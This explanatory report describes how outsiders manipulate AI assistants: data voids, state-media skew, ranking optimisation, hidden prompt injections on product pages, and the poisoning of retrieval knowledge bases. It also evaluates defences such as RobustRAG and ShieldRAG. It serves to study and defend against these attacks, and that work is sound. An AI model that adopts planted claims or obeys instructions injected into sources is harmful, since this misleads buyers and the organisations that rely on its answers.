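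These results differ in the way the data-void explanation predicts. The rate is low for general questions, higher for known propaganda claims and highest in places chosen because they lack reliable coverage. The comparison is rough, because the audits used different models and GDI also counted claims that are only contested. An organisation can't take any of these figures as its own error rate without first knowing how many of its questions fall into data voids.

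Some audits measure whether chatbots give users content from particular sources, rather than whether the answers are wrong. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users content from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This finding doesn't show that users were misled, because an answer can quote such an outlet, name it and reject its claim.

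The method is not only Russian. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank, which an advertising firm created with money from the Israeli government. In nine days the site published about a hundred unsigned "reports" totalling more than half a million words. The article doesn't report whether any chatbot's answers changed.

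GDI suggests that AI companies could exclude sites attributed to hostile states. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect only modest results from this. They had people read 2,183 search results in nine languages, collected in January 2024 with queries about pro-Kremlin narratives. Of these results, 18% supported the narrative in question, ranging from 8% in Hindi to 36% in Russian. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supportive results, because mainstream sites carried such material too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also reports that Wikipedia pages cite the Pravda network as a source, so an assistant that never opens a Pravda site could still pick up its claims.

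### State media where little else is published

State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. The term covers independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose editorial line the government controls. These outlets publish a great many articles, which are usually free to read.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media in large collections of web text that developers use for training. It makes up well under 1% of pages in English but far more in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda. In Norwegian Nynorsk, the entire 7.7% comes from independent broadcasters, while in Serbian written in the Latin alphabet, controlled outlets account for 95.5% of the 7.0% share.

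In the English collection, the share of state-media pages that came from controlled outlets also rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mostly because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web text, while controlled outlets largely remained open to them. Publishers that protect their work this way may leave a gap that less scrupulous sources fill.

These are training collections, and a live search may return a different mix. But Li and colleagues also ran a retrieval experiment on territorial disputes. When they gave models articles from one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers. Asking in English therefore doesn't avoid the problem for a user who distrusts the local-language sources.

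### Where voids occur at work

Few purchasing managers ask about laboratories in Armenia, but ordinary business questions can be just as poorly covered.

Suppose a fourth packaging company, D, opened this spring. The only material about it online is its own site, a couple of directory entries and perhaps a press release. If the manager asks whether D is reliable, the assistant may write a smooth company profile that consists entirely of D's claims about itself. D's competitors could also exploit this gap, because nothing online would contradict a single anonymous post about unpaid debts.

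Obscure regulations differ in that an official text exists, but people may not search for it by its official name. Consultants and suppliers often invent handier names. An employee who uses one of these names in a question may get an answer drawn from the pages of whoever coined it, including their view of which product the rule requires. The names of schemes that have ended cause similar trouble when the authority no longer writes about them. It is safer to look up the official title or number first and use that in the question.

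After a fresh incident, such as a fire at A's factory, people need answers before anyone has reliable ones. Golebiewski and boyd describe how, after the 2017 shooting at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, people online set out to link the killer to the left-wing Antifa movement. They got the claim onto the first page of search results within hours, and Newsweek then repeated it in a headline, attributing it to far-right media. A rumour about A's factory could spread in the same way, especially if somebody profits from a fall in A's orders. This kind of void usually closes by itself, so if the decision can wait a day or two, the manager can ask again.

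Small-language markets may stay thinly covered for years. State media will publish little about packaging film, but they do report on strikes, court cases and large local companies, and supplier checks draw on this material. A company that buys regularly in such a market probably needs someone there who knows the local press.

Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages doesn't solve the problem because new ones can take their place. They recommend filling the void with good material. A company can do this on a small scale for its own assistant by adding D's register entry, accounts and references to the knowledge base once somebody has checked D properly. The next person to ask about D then gets an answer based on more than D's website.

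### Signs of a data void

The most useful warning sign is that an answer rests on few independent sources. Counting the links is not a reliable way to check this, because the sources may share an origin, and even a Wikipedia article may rely on a site that nobody would trust directly. The manager can type the same words into an ordinary search engine and look at the whole first page. If she finds only directories, the company's own pages and sites she has never heard of, she has found the warning sign that the written answer left out. She can also ask the assistant which statements have a second source, but she should open the sources herself, since most of the planted content in Guerra and colleagues' test came without a warning.

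Publication dates are also worth checking. It is odd if every page about a supposedly established material or a ten-year-old rule appeared in the past month, because there should be older documents, such as a standard, a court case or a customer complaint. For a new company or yesterday's fire, only recent pages would exist, so the dates are little help.

If the question contains an unfamiliar term, the manager should try to remember where she got it. If it came from a brochure, a sales call or a post that urged readers to look it up, someone may have chosen it for her to search for. She can ask again, describing the thing in her own words. If the new answer draws on different sources and omits the striking claim, the claim probably depended on the term. Honest companies also give new products new names, which at first appear only on their own pages. In that case the manager needs a test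 report from the seller, because the assistant has nothing else to check the claim against.

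## How ranking changes what an assistant recommends

When little has been written about a subject, an outsider's page may reach the model simply because nothing else fits the question. But a search for packaging film finds far more than the model can use, so the system has to rank the results and leave most of them out. An outsider who raises a page's rank can change the assistant's recommendation even though better sources exist.

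### Three rankings and a cut-off

The search engine ranks pages, then the reranker ranks passages from those pages, and only the top k passages reach the model. The model then orders the options in its answer, and this is the only ranking the purchasing manager sees. A page can top the search results without reaching the model, and the model may put a supplier last even if the passage describing it scored well.

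Search engines and rerankers rank texts largely by how well they fit the question, not by whether they are true. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites experiments in which models given conflicting sources favoured the text that answered the question most directly, often giving less weight to signs of credibility such as scientific references. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), which tests defences, cites other work in which inserted text fooled retrieval systems, rerankers and language models judging relevance.

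Suppose the manager hasn't invited bids yet and asks which film suppliers to approach. The search finds one page for each of six suppliers, and the system gives the model the top five. Supplier C then rewrites its page slightly.

| Supplier | Score before | Place before | Score after | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.840 | 1 | 0.840 | 1 |
| B | 0.810 | 2 | 0.810 | 2 |
| E | 0.780 | 3 | 0.780 | 3 |
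| F | 0.750 | 4 | 0.750 | 4 |
| G | 0.713 | 5 | 0.713 | 6 |
| C | 0.709 | 6 | 0.716 | 5 |

C's score has risen by about 1%, and the model now reads C's page instead of G's. G has changed nothing and its film is as good as before, but the assistant can now recommend that film only from what the model learned in training. If C had started at 0.600, the same rise would have left its page below the cut-off. A small rewrite therefore matters most to a page close to the cut-off.

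Martinez splits the chance that an answer cites a source into three factors:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, if the assistant searches) × P(cited, if retrieved)

If "retrieved" means being among the five passages, C's rewrite raises the middle factor from 0 to 1. The other two factors still limit C's gain. If the assistant searches the web for 80% of such questions and cites half the passages it reads, C will appear in 40% of the answers. Some assistants search less often. In one audit that Martinez cites, ChatGPT answered without a web search 57.8% of the time.

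### Position bias

Position bias is a model's tendency to favour something because of where it appears in the input. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested 50 kinds of product. For each kind, they gave models the web pages of eight competing products in random order and asked for the best products first. All the models tended to favour products whose pages came earlier. Martinez describes a larger experiment, with 252,000 trials on six models, in which relevance and position had the most influence on which source an answer cited first.

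Appearing early isn't always best, however. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) hid an instruction on one page to promote another. On Bing, the instruction worked most often when the page containing it was the last one the model read.

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured position bias in newer systems. They invented 80 brands and, for each, published an original version of one product and five versions produced by different optimisation methods. All six had the same specifications and differed only in their descriptions, their reviews and, in some runs, very slightly in price. The researchers then gave the links to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok and asked for a ranking.

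At equal prices, the strongest method's version came first on ChatGPT for 93.8% of brands when its link was at the top of the list, and for 73.8% when its link was at the bottom. Moving the link to the bottom therefore lowered the rate by 20 points, but the method's wording was still usually enough to put its version first. On Gemini, the same method's version came first 23.8% and 28.8% of the time under the two fixed orders, but 82.5% of the time in a run with links in random order. Position alone can hardly explain that difference, so something else about the runs probably differed.

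### What the early experiments established

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative engine optimisation and reported visibility gains of up to 40%. Sellers of such optimisation often quote this figure as if buyers were guaranteed a high place in ChatGPT.

Martinez describes an experiment in which researchers took the top five Google results for each query, gave them to GPT-3.5 and rewrote one of the five. They then measured how much of the answer's text came from that source, giving more weight to text near the beginning. The best of nine strategies raised this share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. The five sources' shares add up to 100%, so one source can gain only if others lose. Under one strategy, the fifth-ranked source's share rose by 115.1%, while the first-ranked source's share fell by 30.3%.

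The earlier test gave the model all five sources directly. According to *SAGEO Arena* (2026), most later tests also assumed that the model already had the sources, and never checked whether a search would still find a page after it was rewritten. *SAGEO Arena* included retrieval and reranking in its test, using 171,003 documents. Rewriting a page to make it easier to quote can make it harder to find. Martinez reports that pages with optimised main text appeared less often in the top 20 results in this test, and that citations in the final answers fell by about 6%.

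In 2024, Pfrommer and colleagues showed that an outsider can change the order in which an answer mentions products. They injected an instruction into the page of the lowest-ranked product in each category. A product scored 8 if the answer mentioned it first and 1 if it came last. These products' average score rose by between 3.4 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 6.0 points (Llama 3 70B). The instructions written for GPT-4 Turbo also moved products up by almost three places on a Perplexity model with web access.

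Nestaas and colleagues then tested public search assistants. Bing recommended an invented camera in 34.0% of trials without manipulation and in 59.4% when the camera's page contained a hidden instruction. That was slightly more often than it recommended real cameras from established brands (57.9%). The researchers named their own website in the question, so they also did not test whether the assistant would find the page unprompted. Most of their attacks were prompt injections, but in some cases promotional text that addressed the assistant worked without an explicit instruction. Better resistance to injection would therefore not completely prevent this kind of manipulation.

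All these models are now obsolete, and the percentages say little about current ones.

### Each seller gains, all sellers lose

Nestaas and colleagues also studied what happens when competitors manipulate the assistant too. In an invented example with two sellers, the assistant recommends each in 50% of its answers if both are honest. If only one manipulates it, the assistant recommends that seller in 80% of its answers and the other in 10%. If both do, each is recommended in 30%, because the assistant often recommends neither.

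C does better by manipulating whether or not A does, since 80% is more than 50% and 30% is more than 10%. The same is true of A, so both manipulate and end up with 30% each, when they could have had 50% each if neither had manipulated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four products and varied how many of the product pages carried an attack. An honest seller always had a reason to start attacking, but the more sellers did so, the less often the assistants recommended any of them. When several pages carried attacks, Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything, which also left the buyer without a useful answer.

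Ordinary rewriting has a milder outcome. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested methods that don't use hidden instructions. When a method worked, the first sellers to adopt it gained, but their advantage shrank towards zero as others adopted it. Sellers then end up roughly where they started, minus the cost of the rewriting. Many methods didn't help even the first adopter. Martinez notes that only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject gave a significant improvement.

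*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) uses a mathematical model of sellers who repeatedly choose whether to attack. It concludes that search companies would barely reduce the incentive to attack by capping the success rate, and suggests reputation systems that reward honest behaviour over time. Nobody has tested this result on real sellers.

### How often flawed products win

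Ranking a product highly is harmless if the product is good. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) therefore measured how often rewriting gets an assistant to recommend something the user shouldn't buy.

The researchers wrote 600 shopping requests with requirements they could check, 100 for each of six kinds of product, including office chairs, baby monitors and transcription software. ChatGPT's shopping tool collected candidate products and sources for each request. The researchers then picked three products per request that were not the best choice and, for one product at a time, rewrote one source that the seller controlled. They used 22 variants of the rewrite, ranging from single techniques to realistic pages that combined several. Some variants made false claims, some left out an important limitation, and some presented the seller's text as independent advice.

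For comparison, they wrote a truthful version of each source in the same format. This matters because even an honest page might help a product if the page is new and tidy. The table gives averages for the eight realistic variants.

| Model | Flawed product in top three, truthful page | Same, manipulative page | Rise in points | First choice breaks a firm requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 68.0 | 23.0% → 73.4% |
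| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 70.2 | 24.2% → 83.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 76.2 | 16.9% → 75.6% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 78.2 | 41.1% → 90.7% |

The largest increase in this study, and the figure most likely to be quoted, is 83.2 percentage points. It comes from a single variant on Devstral, where the rate rose from 12.7% to 95.9%. The typical effect isn't much smaller, which is unusual in this field.

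When the misleading page changed which evidence Gemma's answer cited, the answer missed the product's decisive flaw in 54.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% when the cited evidence stayed the same. The product reached the top three in 92.8% of the answers that missed the flaw and 58.6% of those that identified it, so a caveat in the text doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking.

Gemma's top three recommendations still included one of the best products in 67.9% of cases, compared with 71.2% when the pages were truthful. A buyer who checks all three against her requirements has a fair chance of finding a good one, but a buyer who orders the first often gets the wrong product.

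These rates apply only when the manipulated page has already reached the model. They come from open-weight models, three of them fairly small, and not from the leading commercial assistants.

Kong and colleagues tested commercial systems and found large differences between them. When the versions differed only slightly in price, the one written with their strongest method ranked first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same texts directly and not as web pages, usually ranked that version last and most often ranked the original first. The method had been tuned partly on ChatGPT's rankings, which may be why it did so badly on Claude. Any two of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini ranked the same version first for only 48.8% to 66.3% of brands. Asking a second assistant is therefore an easy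 way to check whether a recommendation is fragile.

### Old spam fails, new content gets through

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, examined the steps AI search systems take before they answer. They collected 1,000 real spam pages that had succeeded on Google using five old techniques, such as stuffing a page with keywords and building networks of sites that link to each other. They then ran the matching queries on nine AI search systems, three times each.

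The systems blocked attacks at three points. In 15.7% of cases the assistant didn't search at all. Retrieval then failed to return 98.2% of the remaining spam pages, and the final answer left out 85.2% of those that had come through. What survives is the product of the three remainders:

0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0022

About 0.22% of the attacks succeeded, so the systems blocked 99.78%, and retrieval did most of the work.

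Some of this protection is accidental. ChatGPT answered 75.8% of the queries without searching, mostly because it treated a bare keyword as a statement rather than a request to search. The researchers had also chosen pages that ranked well on Google for one exact query. Assistants usually reword the query, and 98.16% of the reworded queries no longer returned the spam page when the team ran them on Google. Any change of wording would probably have had a similar effect, so the 99.78% figure doesn't mean that the systems detected the spam.

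The team then built 450 test websites to compare seven techniques aimed at AI search with an untreated baseline and one old spam technique. On several systems, two of the seven each had about twice the baseline's share of all successes, or more. These shares show which techniques did better than others, but not how often any of them works. The questions were also restricted to the team's own domain. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the test sites, and on another system, Open WebUI, none of the sites appeared in the final answer.

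The models are old (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 among them), but the contrast is plausible. Retrieval filters out pages that match the question poorly or come from obscure sites. Content written to suit an AI assistant is relevant and readable, so these filters are unlikely to reject it.

### A defence and its cost to honest pages

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, tried to block manipulative content at both the reranker and the model. In each test, the reranker chose five of ten pages to pass to the model. One of the ten had been rewritten using one of seven optimisation methods. The rewritten page kept the original's facts, so fact-checking would not have exposed it.

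Their system, GEO Defender, first corrects the reranker. The reranker's scores s can be turned into shares that add up to 1:

π(d) = exp(s(d)) / Σ exp(s(d′))

The correction for a document d is r(d) = log(π_new(d) / π_old(d)). If a page's share falls from 0.30 to 0.06, r is about −1.6. The researchers trained the reranker to make r lower for a rewritten page than for its original or for another honest page on the same question. Another training term keeps the corrections for the two honest pages similar, so that neither gains an advantage over the other.

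The second part is a set of written guidelines that the model receives with the passages. An AI system drafts them by comparing cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed. The results for GPT-5.5 show what each part contributes. Use of honest pages is measured relative to an answer for which all ten candidate pages were honest.

| Defence on GPT-5.5 | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
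|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.36% | 71.67% |
| Corrected reranker only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Written guidelines only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Both parts | 5.03% | 86.68% |

A plain warning about manipulated sources is a poor defence, because it reduced GPT-5.5's use of honest pages by 18 points and its use of the rewritten page by only 9. The corrected reranker alone achieved most of the reduction in the manipulation's success rate, and honest pages were used more than with no defence. Adding the guidelines halved the remaining success rate but reduced the use of honest pages by 12 points.

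Across five models, the full system cut the success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the use of honest pages rose from 87.80% to 94.12%. It also worked on four rewriting methods that the researchers had kept out of its training.

The defence may harm honest pages more than these averages suggest, because they count only the nine pages that nobody had rewritten as honest. A small manufacturer that uses an optimisation method on a truthful, openly signed product page isn't manipulating anyone under the definition given earlier, but the defence would still push its page down. Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion may penalise small publishers who describe their products legitimately, while lax ones favour whoever can produce the most text. The 50.32% also needs a baseline, since an assistant would have used some of these pages in their original form.

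Wen, Liu and colleagues tested simpler measures that require no retraining. The best was to make the model check each important claim against supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking the products. This cut the rate at which flawed products reached the top three from 78.3% to 39.1% on Qwen, but only from 90.9% to 73.2% on Devstral. Telling the model to ignore instructions inside sources made almost no difference, because most of the manipulative pages contained none. Asking for reasons and citations raised the rate on two of three models and made the third model's ranking much worse, so their presence is no reason to trust a recommendation more.

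### Shuffling, masking and removing sources

A recommendation that changes when it shouldn't is a sign that ranking is affecting it. To test for this, an organisation needs the passages the model received, so that it can ask the same question again and change only one thing at a time.

A test of whether page order affects an assistant's recommendations should begin by repeating the question with the order unchanged. When Kong and colleagues did this with ChatGPT, the top product stayed the same for only 80.0% of brands. When they compared two opposite orders, it stayed the same for 75.0%. A single changed answer after a shuffle therefore doesn't show that the order caused it. Martinez cites a proposal to start with seven or eight repetitions per question. If a product comes first in eight of ten repeats with the original order and in two of ten with a new order, chance would produce a difference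 that large only about 2% of the time.

After the baseline, the first test is to shuffle the sources. If C wins mainly when its page is near the top, the recommendation depends on position, and the manager should treat the leading suppliers as tied. That dependence may be ordinary position bias, with no outsider involved. A stable result doesn't rule out manipulation either, because the strongest method in Kong and colleagues' test usually won from the bottom of the list.

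Masking means replacing every supplier's name with a neutral label, in both the text and the web addresses. If C drops in the ranking once it is called "Supplier 3", its name was helping it, usually for an innocent reason. Pfrommer and colleagues swapped names and pages between competing products and found that GPT-4 Turbo relied heavily on the name and very little on the page. A stored note that calls C a preferred supplier could have the same effect, so the assistant's memory is worth checking too. Kong and colleagues also masked names, but those names were labels for rewriting methods, so the small effect they found is weak evidence about real brands.

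The most informative test is to remove the pages that sellers wrote. If C falls from first place to fourth when only independent test reports, delivery logs and trade articles remain, its first place depended on its own page. That page may simply be the only source for C's prices, so the manager should next check which of its claims mattered and whether anyone else confirms them. She should also try removing one page at a time, because C's lead may depend on what looks like an independent buyer's guide but was written by a seller.

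## False documents in an organisation's own knowledge base

If the purchasing manager removes every page that a seller wrote, her assistant is left mostly with her own company's files. She has good reason to trust these more than the web, but outsiders wrote some of them. Knowledge-base poisoning means getting false or misleading documents into the store an assistant retrieves from.

Suppose supplier C attaches a "market overview" to its bid for the packaging film. One paragraph falsely claims that A delivered late eleven times last year. The tender system files the overview with the other papers. Two months later a colleague asks the assistant whether A is reliable, and it replies that company records show repeated delays.

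Some similar problems need different remedies. The company can delete C's overview but not a false page on a public website. An outdated policy is also wrong, but nobody planted it, and better record-keeping would fix it. Marking outside text as data helps against injected instructions but not against the overview, because the model is supposed to take its facts from that data.

### How outside text gets in

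An outsider may be able to add a document without breaking in. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker could edit Wikipedia if the store copies from it, or publish fake news if the store collects pages from the internet. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) adds uploads to a shared repository and tampering with an upstream data source. *PRA-RAG*, a study of defences discussed below, also mentions vendors that bundle other people's content. Outsiders can also add documents through features of ordinary office software that exist for legitimate reasons.

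| Route | What the outsider supplies | How it reaches the store |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | A description of a problem, with attachments | The company indexes closed tickets so that staff can find old solutions |
| E-mail | A message or an attached file | The assistant searches mailboxes, or somebody saves the thread in a project folder |
| Supplier files | Bids, data sheets, certificates | The tender system files them automatically |
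| Shared folders | A document in a folder that two companies use | The index covers the whole folder, whoever added the file |
| Meeting invitations | An agenda or background notes | The calendar accepts invitations from strangers, and the assistant searches it |
| Synchronised public wikis | An edit to a public page | A scheduled job copies the page into the store |

Indexing software usually cuts files into short passages, which can hide where a document came from. A passage from page 14 of C's overview may no longer carry C's name. Someone who opened the PDF would see C's logo on the cover, but the model may receive only the paragraph about A, next to passages from the company's own delivery logs. If the company indexes a copy of a wiki, that copy keeps a false sentence until the next synchronisation, even if the wiki's editors remove it within the hour.

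### Two conditions for a false answer

Zou and colleagues set out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The retrieval condition is that the search returns the document among the top k for the question. The generation condition is that the model then gives the answer the attacker wants, which means that it adopts the document's claim. The chance of success is the product of the two:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, if retrieved)

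If the search returns C's overview for 80% of questions about A, and the model repeats the claim in 60% of those cases, the assistant gives the false answer 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48). Halving either rate lowers this to 24%, and halving both lowers it to 12%. A company could in principle work on whichever rate is easier to reduce, but changing the search can also affect how often the model repeats the claim, because it changes what else the model reads.

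Korn measured both factors on 921 general-knowledge questions, using a store of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and one false document per question. He tested four system designs, all running GPT-5-mini. The plain version of the false document stated a wrong answer in ordinary prose. The adversarial version was written so that the search would return it and the model would accept its answer, and the search returned it almost every time.

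| Design | Plain document retrieved | Adopted, if retrieved | False answers, plain document | False answers, adversarial document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: one search, ten passages | about 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Agent that can search again | about 61.5% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| Debate between models that each read one passage | about 61.5% | 53.2% | 34.2% | 51.9% |
| Program that reads everything on the topic | about 94.5% | 18.9% | 18.7% | 27.0% |

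For the standard design, the product of the two factors is 32.0%, very close to the measured 32.8%. The difference may come from questions where the model gave the same wrong answer without seeing the document.

The design that reads everything typically read about 2,600 passages per question. It came across the plain false document much more often than the standard design did, but gave the false answer less often. Korn's test can't show whether this was because honest passages so heavily outnumbered the false one or because the program compared them more carefully. The debate design gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even when the store contained nothing false, although Korn notes that his version differed from the original.

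The plain document also stands in for ordinary errors, such as an old price list that nobody removed. A company could therefore get many wrong answers of this kind without being attacked.

### What the experiments assume

In the best-known experiment, Zou and colleagues added five planted texts per question to a knowledge base of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the false answer they wanted 97% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' summary of the set-up, the attacker can write to the knowledge base and knows both the question and the answer he wants. Korn objects that when a system retrieves five passages and the attacker has planted five, the model may see no genuine ones. Such a test measures whether a model repeats what it reads, but is a poor measure of how it handles conflicting evidence.

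Studies differ in how much access they assume an attacker has. Tran and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker can add documents but can't read or delete existing ones. Many attacks are also designed for someone with "white-box" access, meaning full knowledge of the retriever or the model. A "black-box" attacker sees at most the inputs and outputs. Tran and colleagues warn that white-box assumptions often don't match real deployments, and that an attack may become much weaker when someone adapts it to another model. But some companies use a retriever that anyone can download, which makes white-box knowledge of that component easy to get.

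It matters a great deal whether the attacker knows the question in advance. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 33 examine attacks with a target fixed in advance. The other 31 examine attacks on future questions or on records the attacker doesn't yet know, but some of these attacks try to extract private data, while others try to change answers. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies cover attacks without a fixed target, and both mainly protect private data.

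*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) gives an idea of what happens when the attacker hasn't foreseen the question. Its store held 12,053 legitimate programming examples and 85 planted ones, and the test used 50 programming tasks that matched neither group. The search returned a planted example for 8 tasks, and the attack succeeded in 6 of those. In the notation above, that is 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12. The result was low because retrieval was low, while adoption remained high. The 75% is a rough figure because it is based on only eight cases.

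### Does a managed store change the picture?

A company may reply that the published success rates greatly overstate the risk because its store is nothing like a copy of Wikipedia. Employees write most of the documents, and an administrator controls who may add more. The company may also argue that an outsider doesn't know how the manager will phrase her question, and that five strange files on one subject would attract attention.

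The objection is largely right for a closed store. If every document comes from a named employee and a second person reviews it, an outsider has to deceive one of them first, and the 97% figure doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

However, few stores are that closed. A tender archive is useful because it contains what suppliers sent. Permissions also tend to loosen over time, for example when a project folder stays open to contractors after the project ends. An outsider who can add documents in one of these ways has the write access that the experiments assume, at least for that part of the store.

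The other assumptions are also more realistic than they sound. C doesn't know the manager's exact words, but it can be fairly sure that somebody will ask about prices, delivery and certificates. It may not need to plant many documents either, because specialised stores are often small. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) tested a store of policy rules in which one planted rule made up 1.6% of the contents, which implies about 60 rules in all. About 85% of the test prompts retrieved that rule. When planted rules made up 7.7% of the store, or about five rules, the average prompt retrieved 2.65 of them, and adding more made little difference. These figures cover only retrieval, and the planted rules were carefully made.

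The experiments may understate the risk in one respect, because they mostly use general-knowledge questions, which models can often answer from training. No model learned A's delivery record in training, so a model has no knowledge of its own to check C's overview against.

Whether the published rates are too high therefore depends mainly on who can write to the knowledge base. None of these experiments measured poisoning in a working company, so a company shouldn't use their percentages as estimates of its own risk.

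### Lowering the chance of retrieval

Limiting who can add or change documents in the knowledge base is the natural first defence, because a document that never enters it can't be retrieved. Research has paid little attention to this approach. Of the 56 defence studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only four describe defences that act mainly on the knowledge base itself, and two of those trace false answers after they occur.

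A company can list every feed and account that can add documents, and close those it doesn't need. It can put outside material in a separate index, which the assistant searches only when a question concerns that material. Each passage, not just each file, should also carry a record of where it came from, who wrote it and when it changed. The software can then apply rules based on that record, such as accepting a supplier's document as evidence about that supplier's own offer but never about a competitor. This rule would have kept C's overview out of the answer about A.

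The rule has a drawback, because a competitor is sometimes the first to correctly report that A's factory has closed. Provenance also doesn't show whether a claim is true. If C exaggerates its own punctuality, the record will correctly list C as the author, but somebody still has to compare the claim with the delivery logs.

Filters act later, on the passages the search returns. They check for signs such as statistically unusual wording, suspiciously similar passages, or contradictions with other passages. Zou and colleagues found that neither detecting unusual wording nor rephrasing the question before the search was sufficient. Xu and colleagues explain that recent planted documents are fluent and fit in with the rest of the store, while many filters are still designed to detect abnormal text. A filter that searches for groups of similar passages also has little to detect when there is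 only one planted document.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that most research concerns answers that are plainly right or wrong, so the defences look for errors. If C sends three genuine test reports in which its film does best and leaves out the four in which it doesn't, a fact-checker will find nothing wrong with the three it sent, but the assistant may still give the manager a very misleading comparison.

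### Limiting what one document can do

Other defences try to stop a false passage from deciding the answer even if it reaches the model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that divides passages into groups and has the model answer the question from each group separately. If ten passages are divided into five pairs, one false passage can affect only one of the five answers. In one version, the system counts how many of the answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords, and has the model write a final answer from the rest.

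With this design, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answers to some questions will stay correct whatever the malicious passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The proof holds up to a fixed number of malicious passages, usually one in ten in their tests. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nothing was planted, and a correct answer was guaranteed under attack for 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly, with no guarantee for any of them. RobustRAG may still answer the questions without a guarantee correctly under attack. It reduced the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

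The guarantee is possible only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. If the store contains one passage from the delivery log about A and one from C's overview, counting passages can't show which is right. A company with a single authoritative record on a subject should give that record priority instead of counting it equally with other passages.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a different bound, which limits how far planted text can shift the meaning of the combined evidence. The method forms many small combinations of the retrieved passages and looks for the region of meaning where most combinations lie. It needs more than half of the combinations to be free of planted text. Ten passages, for example, form 45 possible pairs. Two planted passages leave a majority of 28 clean pairs, but three leave only 21. With 20% of the passages poisoned, the method had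 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one set of questions. The bound doesn't guarantee that the final answer is correct.

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches twice but has no formal guarantee. The system drops passages that share unusually few or many words with the question, then answers from each remaining passage separately. It uses each provisional answer to search for more evidence, leaving out the passages that produced those answers. Finally, the model removes unsupported claims from the new evidence and combines the rest with what it learned in training.

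Wei and colleagues compared several defences on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, using Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved passages. The planted documents came from a mix of three attack methods. TrustRAG, an earlier defence, removes clusters of very similar passages and compares the rest with the model's own knowledge.

| Defence | Correct, nothing planted | One planted: correct / false | Five planted: correct / false | Model calls | Running time |
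|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% / 22% | 30% / 64% | 1 | 1.0× |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 50% / 15% | 29% / 58% | 11 | 3.4× |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 78% / 3% | 68% / 13% | 3 | 2.0× |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 84% / 3% | 77% / 5% | 9 | 4.9× |

"False" here means the attacker's chosen answer. ShieldRAG did best but took almost five times as long as a system without a defence. With one planted document, TrustRAG and ShieldRAG both limited false answers to 3%, but TrustRAG took less than half as long. RobustRAG lost 23 points of accuracy even when nothing was planted, whereas Xiang and colleagues had found no loss. The two tests used different questions and numbers of passages. Five planted documents can also easily break the majority that RobustRAG needs.

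ShieldRAG doesn't always improve accuracy on clean questions. With another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, and a different retriever, its accuracy on the same set was 70%, compared with 79% without a defence. It was also less effective against an attacker who knew the filter's settings and could revise the planted documents up to ten times per question. On a harder set of questions, these advantages raised the attacker's success rate from 20% to 27% and lowered accuracy from 56% to 51%.

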